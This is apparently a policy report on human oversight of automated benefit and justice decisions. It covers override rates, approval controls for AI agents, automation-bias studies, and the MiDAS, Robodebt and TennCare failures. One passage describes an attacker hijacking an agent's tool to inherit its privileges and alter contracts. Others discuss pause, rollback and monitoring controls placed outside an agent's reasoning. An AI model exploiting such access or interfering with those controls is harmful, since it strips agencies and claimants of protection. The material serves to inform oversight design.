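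Finally, targets should not reward agreement with the system. A caseworker with a daily quota will tend to choose the faster option, and a manager who uses agreement as a quality score penalizes reviewers for overriding the system, even when they are right. A fall in overrides just before a monthly target is due is a sign of this problem. Rewarding disagreement would also be a mistake, because people in badly designed oversight jobs may override correct outputs to feel needed. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) recommends work that people find motivating and can master. Such work may make good intentions more likely, though it cannot stop someone with bad ones.

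### How to read an override rate

Override rates are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Suppose caseworkers review 1,000 flagged claims and correctly override ten, a rate of 1%. They caught every error if the system wrongly flagged only those ten claims, but missed 290 if it wrongly flagged 300. A high rate is also ambiguous, since the system may be poor or reviewers may be rejecting sound results.

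To tell these cases apart, an agency needs an estimate of the system's error rate that does not depend on the original reviewers. Experienced staff could review a random sample of accepted flags again, without seeing the score or the first decision. The agency could also add test files with known errors to the queue and count how many the reviewers find. Experts disagree about some fraud cases, and test files may look artificial, but both methods measure whether people detect errors. For AI agents, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly recommends measuring detection, the quality and speed of interventions, mental workload and recovery, not just whether an approval button exists.

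A near-zero override rate is still a good reason to investigate. It is most worrying when successful appeals or repeat reviews show that the system makes many mistakes.

### Where in the process to intervene

Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions can prevent only the errors that are still preventable when the case arrives. The benefits agency has five main places to intervene:

| Place | Who acts | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
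|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agency sets a threshold | Program managers and the oversight team | Large numbers of unnecessary flags and payment holds | Mistakes in unusual cases, or faults that a later update introduces |
| Before an adverse decision takes effect | A caseworker | A wrongful refusal in that case | Harm from the earlier payment hold, or errors in claims that nobody reviews |
| During operation | The oversight team | The spread of a fault to more claims | Harm that occurred before anyone noticed |
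| By sampling afterwards | Staff who did not make the original decisions | Repetition of errors, including missed fraud | The original harm, or rare faults that the sample misses |
| On appeal | The claimant and a different employee | A wrong decision becoming permanent | Hardship during the wait, or errors that nobody appeals |

The choice of threshold affects more people than any other choice, but reviewers usually give it the least attention. A lower threshold catches more fraud but typically also flags more honest claimants. A caseworker cannot correct that balance by reviewing a single file. The agency has to decide how many wrongful holds it will accept for each fraud it finds, and it should do so before the system affects any claimant.

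Having a person review every case before a refusal requires the most staff. An agency can reduce the work by sending only uncertain cases to people. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the system produces a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has one answer, the decision goes ahead automatically, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. The method has improved accuracy on certain tasks, but some sets will still omit the correct answer, including sets with only one answer. An agency should therefore be reluctant to use it for automatic refusals.

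How much an agency learns from sampling depends on sample size. If a fault affects one claim in a thousand, a random sample of 500 claims has about a 61% chance of containing no affected claim. Appeals are biased differently, because they come from people who know that something went wrong and have the time and confidence to object. A low number of appeals is therefore no better proof of quality than a low number of overrides.

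### How AI agents change the task

A fraud score gives an overseer one output to check, but an AI agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything for a person to read. Suppose the benefits agency adds an agent that collects missing evidence. It reads the file, asks an employer for wage records, writes to the claimant, updates the case and extends or lifts the payment hold. A caseworker who approves the task at the start agrees to all these actions without seeing them, and one who reads only the final case note learns of them after the letters have gone out. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* describes a request for approval after an irreversible action as "notification rather than control".

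Permission limits come first because they work even when nobody is monitoring the system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool used by a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The attacker inherits the agent's privileges, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed the actions, so a later reviewer might find nothing wrong.

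The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them unrestricted access. By that standard, the benefits agency's new agent should not control payment holds. The agency could let it read the relevant file and draft letters, but give it no credentials for the payment system.

The agency has to decide which of the agent's permitted actions need a person's approval. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions by consequence. Low-risk reading goes ahead with a log entry, medium-risk operations must pass automated checks, and payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders need fresh human approval. Singapore's framework, as described in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), also treats unusual behaviour by the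 agent as a reason to ask for approval. Agencies should judge whether an action is reversible by its effects on the claimant. An employee can lift a payment hold in seconds, but lifting it does not reverse an eviction that the missed payment may have caused.

More approvals do not always give an overseer more control, because people who see many requests start to approve them without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. But if requests are too rare, the first one may come after the damage is done. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* treats the right number as an unsolved research problem. One partial remedy, suggested by *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), is to show the person the whole plan before the agent starts, then ask again only when a step is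 irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope.

A person must also be able to pause the agent, redirect it or withdraw its permissions during a task. Bengio and colleagues recommend building these controls outside the agent's reasoning process, so that it cannot interfere with them. They also recommend steps short of a full shutdown, such as slowing the agent or cutting off one tool. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes suspending only the steps that depend on the action awaiting approval. The benefits agent could continue to request wage records while a letter to the claimant waits for a caseworker's approval, and then check the letter against the new records before sending it. Managers would then face less pressure to drop approvals because of delays.

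Rollback restores an earlier state after a mistake. Bengio and colleagues describe Google Cloud's version, which groups an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse them together. This works well for changes to a case record but poorly for anything that has left the agency. If the agent wrongly releases a payment, the agency can correct its accounts but must still recover the money from someone who may have spent it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that rollback may be impossible for consequential actions and that close oversight can cost so much that it defeats the purpose of using an agent. Both points are reasons to give agents narrow permissions rather than plan to repair their mistakes later.

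Australia has written several of these controls into a standard for its government agencies. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced in June that agencies using AI agents should monitor them in real time and be able to intervene, pause or stop them. The standard also calls for human review at key stages and extends monitoring to agents and tools in outside systems. An agency can do that for procured AI only if the vendor gives it access.

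Many developers and governments also favour graduated autonomy, in which an agent needs fewer approvals as it proves reliable. This lets reviewers focus on the actions that matter most. But a good record also makes automation bias more likely, so people may be least alert when a reliable agent fails. The record also applies only to the version that was used, so if the vendor replaces the underlying model, the agency should restore the earlier approval requirements until the new version has proved reliable.

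## Do human reviewers catch AI errors?

Human reviewers catch some AI errors and miss many others. In the best-documented government case, child-welfare staff often did not follow risk scores that a software fault had distorted. US judges have also departed from risk scores, but often in ways that made outcomes harsher or less equal.

Automation bias can cause two kinds of error. A caseworker who refuses a claim because of a wrong fraud flag makes an error of commission, while one who overlooks fraud because the system raised no flag makes an error of omission. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a system's output even when they have evidence that it is more reliable than their own judgment.

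Reviewers may also follow the system only when it confirms what they already believe, which researchers call selective adherence. In experiments on evaluating teachers, participants did not generally defer to an algorithm's prediction, but they tended to follow a prediction of low performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. An overall override rate would not reveal this problem.

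### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool to help them decide which calls to investigate. The tool used administrative records to score risk from 1 to 20. If a child's predicted risk of removal from home scored 18 or more, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

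The county later discovered that database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some of the model's inputs, so workers had sometimes seen the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 referrals. A deliberate experiment would have been unethical because it would have meant showing staff false scores about children at risk.

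Workers used the tool in choosing which cases to investigate. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it was introduced, but afterwards they chose more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the others. They also used their own judgment. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the rest. The outcomes supported these choices, since the county opened services for the family in more than half of the investigated cases with understated scores, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

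Workers were less successful when the tool overstated the risk. They investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake, a modest difference of nine percentage points. Some investigations of the mistakenly labelled cases may have been justified, because the call could contain worrying information that the score did not cover. In a fraud system, overstated risk harms honest claimants, so the Allegheny result is less reassuring about wrong fraud flags than about missed cases.

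De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test why the staff did as well as they did, but suggest two main reasons. Workers could still see the original records, which contained the correct family history even when the tool had misread it. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A caseworker who reads only an LLM's summary will not see the correct information if the summary is wrong, and one who joins after the system arrives may never learn to make the decisions without it.

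The staff also appear to have compensated for the fault without identifying it. They saw only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that seeing the inputs might have helped the staff find the problem. It might also have led them to stop checking the original records.

### Judges who receive risk scores

Some US courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be rearrested if released before trial. Supporters expected these scores to reduce pretrial detention sharply. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, later research found either no effect or a much smaller reduction than expected, largely because judges varied widely in how often they followed the recommendations.

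Judges also tended to depart from the scores in favour of detention. Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several jurisdictions, including research by Stevenson, that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants. Albright found that the racial gap in detention grew in Kentucky after courts introduced a score. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues' summary of that study, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more often, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

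Judges have to weigh facts that the score leaves out, so an override is not necessarily a mistake. But it is difficult to justify consistently treating Black defendants more harshly than others with the same score. These judges met several of the conditions for effective oversight, including legal authority, professional training and access to the case, yet their use of discretion introduced new inequalities. The Allegheny study found no comparable racial difference in willingness to follow the tool.

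### Recommendations that discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminated (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first recruited 528 people to act as job or loan applicants, who added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much borrowed money to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict the results. A "generic" model included gender and nationality as inputs, and a "fair" model did not.

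In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. Some worked alone, while others received recommendations from the fair or the generic AI. The screen showed how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. The researchers warned those using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

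The warning and the explanations did not make the professionals more cautious, and they followed the generic AI as often as the fair one. They followed neither closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. But this weak influence still changed the overall result. Professionals who worked alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men and also discriminated against Italians. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

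The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That conclusion is sound, but the experiment does not show that the professionals failed to notice the discrimination. The researchers paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had performed, and most would have earned more by following either of the two AI systems completely. Participants could therefore have noticed the bias and accepted it. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. A caseworker whose manager wants more fraud findings may also set aside their own view of fairness.

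HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a related experiment at the University of Washington. Participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The four qualified candidates had equal credentials, so a preference among them could not reflect merit. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them control its bias but meant that participants were not using a real hiring product.

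### Wrong advice in a military task

Some of the largest experiments on automation bias concern national security. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries ten seconds or less to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed friendly or enemy planes. Participants then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, which the researchers attributed to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

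People with a moderate knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated probability of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% for those with the most. This suggests that a little knowledge of AI can make people more willing to defer to it. The figures don't show how often people made errors, because changing an answer was the right choice when the advice was correct.

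In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated probability of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Across all the trials analysed, including those with correct advice, the figures were 3.9% and 9.0%.

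The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told it had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested. The comparable public sample made almost no distinction. This supports giving agency reviewers the system's actual test results, though they would need enough training to use them.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they could not establish this. The cadets volunteered in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, before most people had used an AI chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with the public's 52%, although the main comparison adjusted for this.

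Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but that figure is probably too high. The number of trials analysed is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change. The experiment could not measure errors of omission, because participants always gave an answer before seeing any advice. A benefits agency would need a different test to learn whether its staff notice suspicious claims that the system has not flagged.

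### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

Catching some errors does not guarantee a better overall result, because reviewers may also reject correct outputs. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of over 100 experiments and found that people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve performance when people were better at the task than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better.

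Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with AI agents searching the literature and extracting the results. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely individual results vary:

| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
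|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, against human alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| Human with AI, against the better of human or AI alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

On a test where scores have a standard deviation of ten points, the 2026 figures would mean that people with AI scored about five points higher than people alone, but three or four points lower than the better of people alone or AI alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included a test of the AI alone, so there is much less evidence for the loss than for the gain. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process. But the two analyses used almost entirely different studies, which makes their agreement more convincing.

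These averages mostly measure how well people perform with AI's help, while an oversight team usually needs to know how many serious mistakes a reviewer stops. The experiments covered many tasks, including creative work, and some measured speed instead of accuracy. A reviewer might slightly lower average accuracy and still be worth having because they prevent a few disastrous decisions. An agency that makes this argument should be able to show that its reviewers catch those cases.

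### What helps reviewers notice errors

Having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's output is one of the better-supported remedies. Green, who is generally sceptical of human review, cites experiments in which this improved how people worked with algorithms. But everyone in the aircraft experiments gave a first answer before receiving advice, and some still changed a right answer to a wrong one. This approach also takes longer, because a caseworker has to assess the file before seeing the AI's output.

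Reviewers also need information that the system lacked or misread. The Allegheny workers had the phone call and the correct records, so they could notice a problem without being better at statistics than the model. In the benefits agency, this information might come from a conversation with the claimant or a letter from an employer. A reviewer who uses exactly the same data as the system is far less likely to find a mistake.

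A related approach is to give people and AI different parts of the work. For example, the system could compare declared income with wage records, and the caseworker could judge whether the claimant's explanation for a mismatch was credible. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI divided the work, but the finding is exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

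Training helps, but Green cites research showing that automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. The content of the training probably matters. The curve that Horowitz and Kahn found means a short general introduction to AI might make beginners overconfident, although they compared people with different backgrounds and did not test a course. The reason for having reviewers practice deciding cases without the system is clearer, since practice would preserve the skill that the Allegheny staff already had.

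Feedback could plausibly help reviewers catch more errors, but these studies offer little direct evidence that it does. The professionals Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's were right, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override it. A benefits agency could tell caseworkers which of their refusals were later overturned on appeal. It would also need to recheck some approved claims, or caseworkers would hear only about the times they had been too strict.

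Working conditions also affect how much people rely on automated advice. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on it more when they were under time pressure or their tasks were complex, and less when they had to answer to others for their decisions. Fraud reviewers often handle complex cases under time pressure.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI explanations help reviewers. Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which explanations increased trust even though they were unrelated to how the algorithm worked. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, explanations did not stop people from following the discriminatory AI. But in the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it gave an explanation.

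These findings may be compatible. If an AI is usually right, an explanation that makes people agree with it more often will raise their average performance, but may also make them less likely to notice the AI's mistakes. An agency should therefore test explanations on cases the system got wrong. Asking reviewers whether they find the explanations helpful will not reveal the problem.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

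Green examined 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions. Others require that people have discretion to depart from the algorithm's output, and the strictest require "meaningful" human oversight. Green argues that all of them assume people can oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests they cannot do reliably.

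Rules against fully automated decisions are easy to satisfy with a nominal reviewer. Giving the reviewer real discretion does not solve the problem, because people often override algorithms in the wrong cases. Requiring "meaningful" oversight does not solve it either. Green found that none of the policies defines meaningful oversight, but they treat the power to override, an understanding of the system and consideration of all relevant information as central to it. Reviewers commonly have the power to override already and use it badly. Explanations do not reliably help them understand the system, and an algorithm can change which factors people emphasise without their realising it.

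The task is also contradictory. An agency often buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to check its predictions. Green considers checking a prediction harder than making one.

Green also concludes from this that oversight requirements make flawed systems look acceptable. Officials who would hesitate to let an unreliable tool make decisions alone may approve it once a person is involved. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score that can never change a decision has no purpose. If it can change decisions, the court was relying on judges to recognise when it was wrong.

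A human reviewer also gives vendors and senior officials someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed a poor investigation, even though he admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives made mistakes, but they had not chosen to buy the system.

Green's alternative is "institutional oversight". Before adopting a high-stakes algorithm, an agency would have to justify in writing why it is suitable and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. The suitable role for the algorithm would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much individual judgment the decision requires:

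| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm makes most or all decisions | People decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit |

To gather evidence about reviewers, developers would first study how ordinary people use the algorithm, then test it with the professionals who would use it at work. Agencies would keep monitoring overrides after adopting the algorithm. Few current rules require such evidence, and OMB's M-25-21 does not.

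### Is imperfect review better than none?

The Allegheny study is the best evidence against the strongest version of Green's argument. It shows that trained staff can recognise some wrong scores in real cases, even when overriding them takes extra effort. It also weakens the claim that people cannot check a system that predicts better than they do, because the workers had information the system had misread. Green acknowledges the study but gives more weight to the larger body of contrary evidence. Much of that comes from experiments, and De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that even well-designed trials can fail to show how people act in real social policy settings.

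Yet the study supports Green's demand for proof. Allegheny's screeners and Kentucky's judges both had the authority to depart from a score, but the results were very different. An agency could not have predicted from its policy documents which group its reviewers would resemble.

A reviewer who catches only some errors may still be better than no reviewer, as people often reply to Green, but that depends partly on whether reviewers can tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose 300 of 1,000 fraud flags are wrong. Caseworkers who clear 60% of the wrong flags and 10% of the right ones spare 180 honest claimants and let 70 fraudulent claims through. If they instead clear 40% of all flags, whether right or wrong, they spare 120 honest claimants and let 280 fraudulent claims through, a result the agency could get by clearing 40% of flags at random.

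Whether human review helps also depends on what reviewers have the power to do. A caseworker who can only clear flags cannot make things worse for honest claimants if the alternative is automatic refusal. But a judge may be able to detain someone the system recommended releasing. Agencies could reduce this risk by letting one reviewer override the system in a person's favour but requiring a second opinion before anyone imposes a harsher outcome than the system recommended.

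Green disagrees with this reply more fundamentally about what human review should be compared with. If an agency would have refused claims automatically anyway, adding even a mediocre reviewer helps. But if it would never have bought the tool without the promise of human review, the fair comparison is between the tool with its reviewer and the agency's older checks. In the example, the better group of caseworkers still wrongly refuses 120 honest claimants, which is an improvement only if the agency wrongly refused more before.

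The same comparison can also count against Green's argument. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, people with AI generally outperformed people without it, so delaying a good tool also has a drawback, and the existing process may contain many human errors that nobody has measured. The results vary too much between tasks for an agency to predict from them whether its own fraud system will help. This is a reason to test a system before adopting it, rather than trusting reviewers in general or refusing to rely on them at all.

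Such a test can be simple. The benefits agency could take several hundred old claims whose correct outcomes it has established, including some that the system flags wrongly. Some caseworkers would decide the claims without AI, and others would decide them with the system's flags and summaries. The agency would also record what the system would have done alone. If the caseworkers with AI wrongly refuse more honest claimants than those without it, the agency should fix the tool or the review process before buying, rather than rely on reviewers to compensate.

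## What happened when agencies automated without enough review?

Automated systems in Michigan, Australia and Tennessee led agencies to accuse people of fraud they had not committed, demand money they did not owe and end health coverage they were entitled to. Court rulings and official inquiries document all three cases. More reviewers would probably have reduced the harm in Michigan, but in every case the rules reviewers had to apply mattered at least as much as how many reviewers there were.

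### Michigan's fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) looked for discrepancies between the wages employers reported and the unemployment benefits people claimed, and sent a questionnaire to each person it flagged. MiDAS had no means of judging intent, but it recorded intentional fraud if the person did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, according to *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a ruling of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. It did the same if the person chose certain multiple-choice answers, even when they also indicated that they had not meant to give false information.

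The system then billed each person for the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the person did not pay, the system moved to intercept their tax refunds, and the agency could then take money from their wages.

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired FAST Enterprises in 2011 to configure the company's commercial software. The agency supplied the "logic trees", the branching rules that determined who had committed fraud, and one of its managers testified that the agency alone controlled them. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, traces the project to the recession that began in 2008. The agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and the state's auditor had found that it might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments.

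CSG Government Solutions, a consulting company, had advised the agency to have the software recommend decisions and an examiner review them. Even under this design, agreeing with the software would have been easier than disagreeing, because an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. The agency instead wanted to automate as many parts of the process as possible, according to a summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a Sixth Circuit appeals court ruling in the same dispute.

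Examiners could still decide cases, but they applied the same logic trees. In one claimant's case, the agency's witness concluded that an examiner had made the fraud findings. But the system's log showed "batch", the label for an automatic step, beside changes that took a few seconds and were made between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. An early state review found that 93% of the findings it examined were wrong, as reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). That often-quoted figure covers only some of the cases. The agency later reviewed every case in which the person had received a fraud penalty and had not appealed. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, gives these results:

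| How the agency first decided the case | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, the percentages imply about 44,000 wrong findings. Carr estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, some of whom had more than one case. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. They could still owe the overpayment, but not a penalty of up to four times that amount.

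The errors came to light through appeals. By spring 2014, claimants were showing judges records that disproved the fraud accusations, according to Government Technology. Claimants had already sent these records to Michigan's unemployment agency, which had not considered them. The backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, as FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions that August, more than a year after judges began to see the problem. The state later prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

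Compensation took much longer. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. Claimants had filed a class action, *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, in 2015, which led to two major Michigan Supreme Court rulings, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022). The parties announced a $20 million settlement in October 2022, and a court gave it final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

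The settlement covered about 3,000 people. Carr writes that many claimants had lost homes or gone bankrupt by then. The state also chose the consulting firm Deloitte to replace its claims technology with a $78 million system, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context* (2023).

### Australia's Robodebt

In July 2016, Australia's Department of Human Services launched an online system, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare overpayments. The system compared the income people had declared with annual figures from the tax office. If someone did not provide details for each fortnight, it divided their annual income by 26 and treated the result as their fortnightly income.

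Australian law bases these benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Someone might earn A$26,000 during six months of work, then correctly claim benefits for six months without work. Averaging their earnings over the year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 each time they claimed.

The department, not a vendor, developed the proposal, and the government adopted it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that reported in 2023.

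Before Robodebt, a compliance officer investigated each discrepancy. According to Meers, Durvasula and colleagues in *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration*, the officer asked the person for payslips. If these did not settle the matter, the officer generally used legal powers to get payroll records from the employer. Officers could average annual income only after trying "every possible means" of finding the real figures. The department could investigate only about 20,000 discrepancies a year this way.

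The new system sent about 20,000 letters a week, and the department expected to make 783,000 assessments in the first year. It reached this scale by making recipients do most of the officers' work. People had to find earnings records up to six years old, which nobody had warned them to keep. Some former recipients never received the letter because the department had an old address. If people did not respond, the system used the average.

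The Royal Commission found "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" during this phase of Robodebt, as quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023). About 526,000 people received debt notices under the scheme, according to Information Age's *Crude and cruel*.

By December 2016, recipients and the media were complaining loudly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in January 2017 and criticised the system's fairness and clarity. But Meers and colleagues, who worked on that inquiry, wrote in 2017 that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. The Ombudsman's office had checked that the calculation method had not changed, but this did not establish that the method was lawful.

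In November 2014, the Department of Social Services received advice that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019, and the government ended it in 2020.

Australia is still paying for the scheme. A first settlement paid out about A$112 million in 2022. In June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. People who choose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028, 12 years after the online system began.

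The total cost to the government exceeds A$2.4 billion, according to AAP's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. Some of the people affected went deeply into debt, went without food or died by suicide as a result.

### Tennessee's Medicaid system

In 2019, Tennessee launched the Tennessee Eligibility Determination System (TEDS) to decide who qualifies for TennCare, the state's Medicaid program, which provides public health insurance for people with low incomes or disabilities. TEDS can make these decisions without human involvement. Each month before the pandemic, TennCare handled about 100,000 annual renewals and 200,000 checks after a change in someone's circumstances.

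Deloitte designed and built TEDS and still maintained it at the time of the trial. A state official had the final say over its design and updates, according to *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a ruling of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee. Gizmodo reported in *Judge Rules $400 Million Algorithmic System Illegally Denied Thousands* that Deloitte and other contractors built the wider system for more than $400 million.

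TennCare kept employees in the process, but they often failed to correct errors made by its software, TEDS. For several months, TEDS did not consistently load information showing that some people qualified because they had once received federal disability payments. Until 2020, employees had to look for some of this information by hand, and they did not always do so.

TennCare also weakened appeals. Its lawyers could close an appeal without a hearing if they found no "valid factual dispute", meaning a disagreement that would entitle the person appealing to relief if that person were right. But TennCare's notices often gave people too little information to know what had gone wrong.

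In 2019, for example, a woman with severe lung disease qualified for coverage automatically because she received federal disability payments. TEDS did not detect this. TennCare sent her a questionnaire with no question about those payments, and later asked her to identify the agency's mistake. It closed her appeal when she did not provide the facts it wanted. She had no coverage for two months and avoided treatment because she could not pay for it.

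The plaintiffs alleged that TennCare's practices had caused thousands of people to lose coverage. More than 179,000 people received notices that cited 95 pages of regulations instead of the specific rule behind the decision. TennCare also told people in the notices that it had considered them for different kinds of coverage. The court found this misleading because TEDS had not consistently done so.

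TennCare depended on the people affected to discover some of the errors. When it moved its records into TEDS, it merged one woman's family with another family that had the same case number, then sent her letters to the wrong address. She found out that she and her five children had lost coverage only when she phoned. The call-centre worker wrongly told her that her only option was to reapply. TennCare could not tell which other families it had mixed up, so it relied on them to appeal or reapply.

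In 2020 TennCare began confirming with the federal government that a person's disability payments had stopped before denying coverage on that basis. A group of enrollees sued the same year. In August 2024, after a five-day trial, the court ruled that TennCare had violated the Medicaid Act, the constitutional right to due process and disability law. The judge wrote that TennCare "sat on its hands for months before it fixed system-wide errors", as quoted in NCLEJ's *Federal court*. The plaintiffs did not seek damages, so there was no settlement like those in Michigan and Australia.

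### What carries over to current AI

These systems mostly followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. The Michigan court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the Royal Commission described Robodebt as "a system of business rules". TEDS also ran on business rules. The three cases therefore provide little evidence of how often a modern fraud model or LLM makes mistakes, but much better evidence of what happens when an agency acts on a mistake automatically.

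An agency can repeat Michigan's error with any technology if it treats a missing reply as proof of fraud. Suppose the invented benefits agency asks a flagged claimant for more evidence, and its software refuses the claim when no reply arrives. A more accurate fraud score would not make the missing reply better evidence of fraud, because the letter may have gone to an old address.

Machine learning could also preserve the errors of an older system. If Michigan had trained a fraud model on MiDAS's findings, the model would have learned partly to predict who fails to answer a questionnaire. It could have scored well when tested against the same records, because they labeled those people as fraudsters.

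Errors in fixed rules are usually easier to trace than errors in learned models. TEDS, for example, had a defect that stopped it from automatically giving children a temporary form of coverage when it gave that coverage to their parents. Once staff know about such a defect, they can search for every affected family, provided the records are sound. A learned fraud score can be wrong about one claimant without containing a faulty rule to search for, and an LLM may summarise the same file differently if it is run twice. Agencies that use these systems need to check samples of individual cases as well as the instructions they gave the system.

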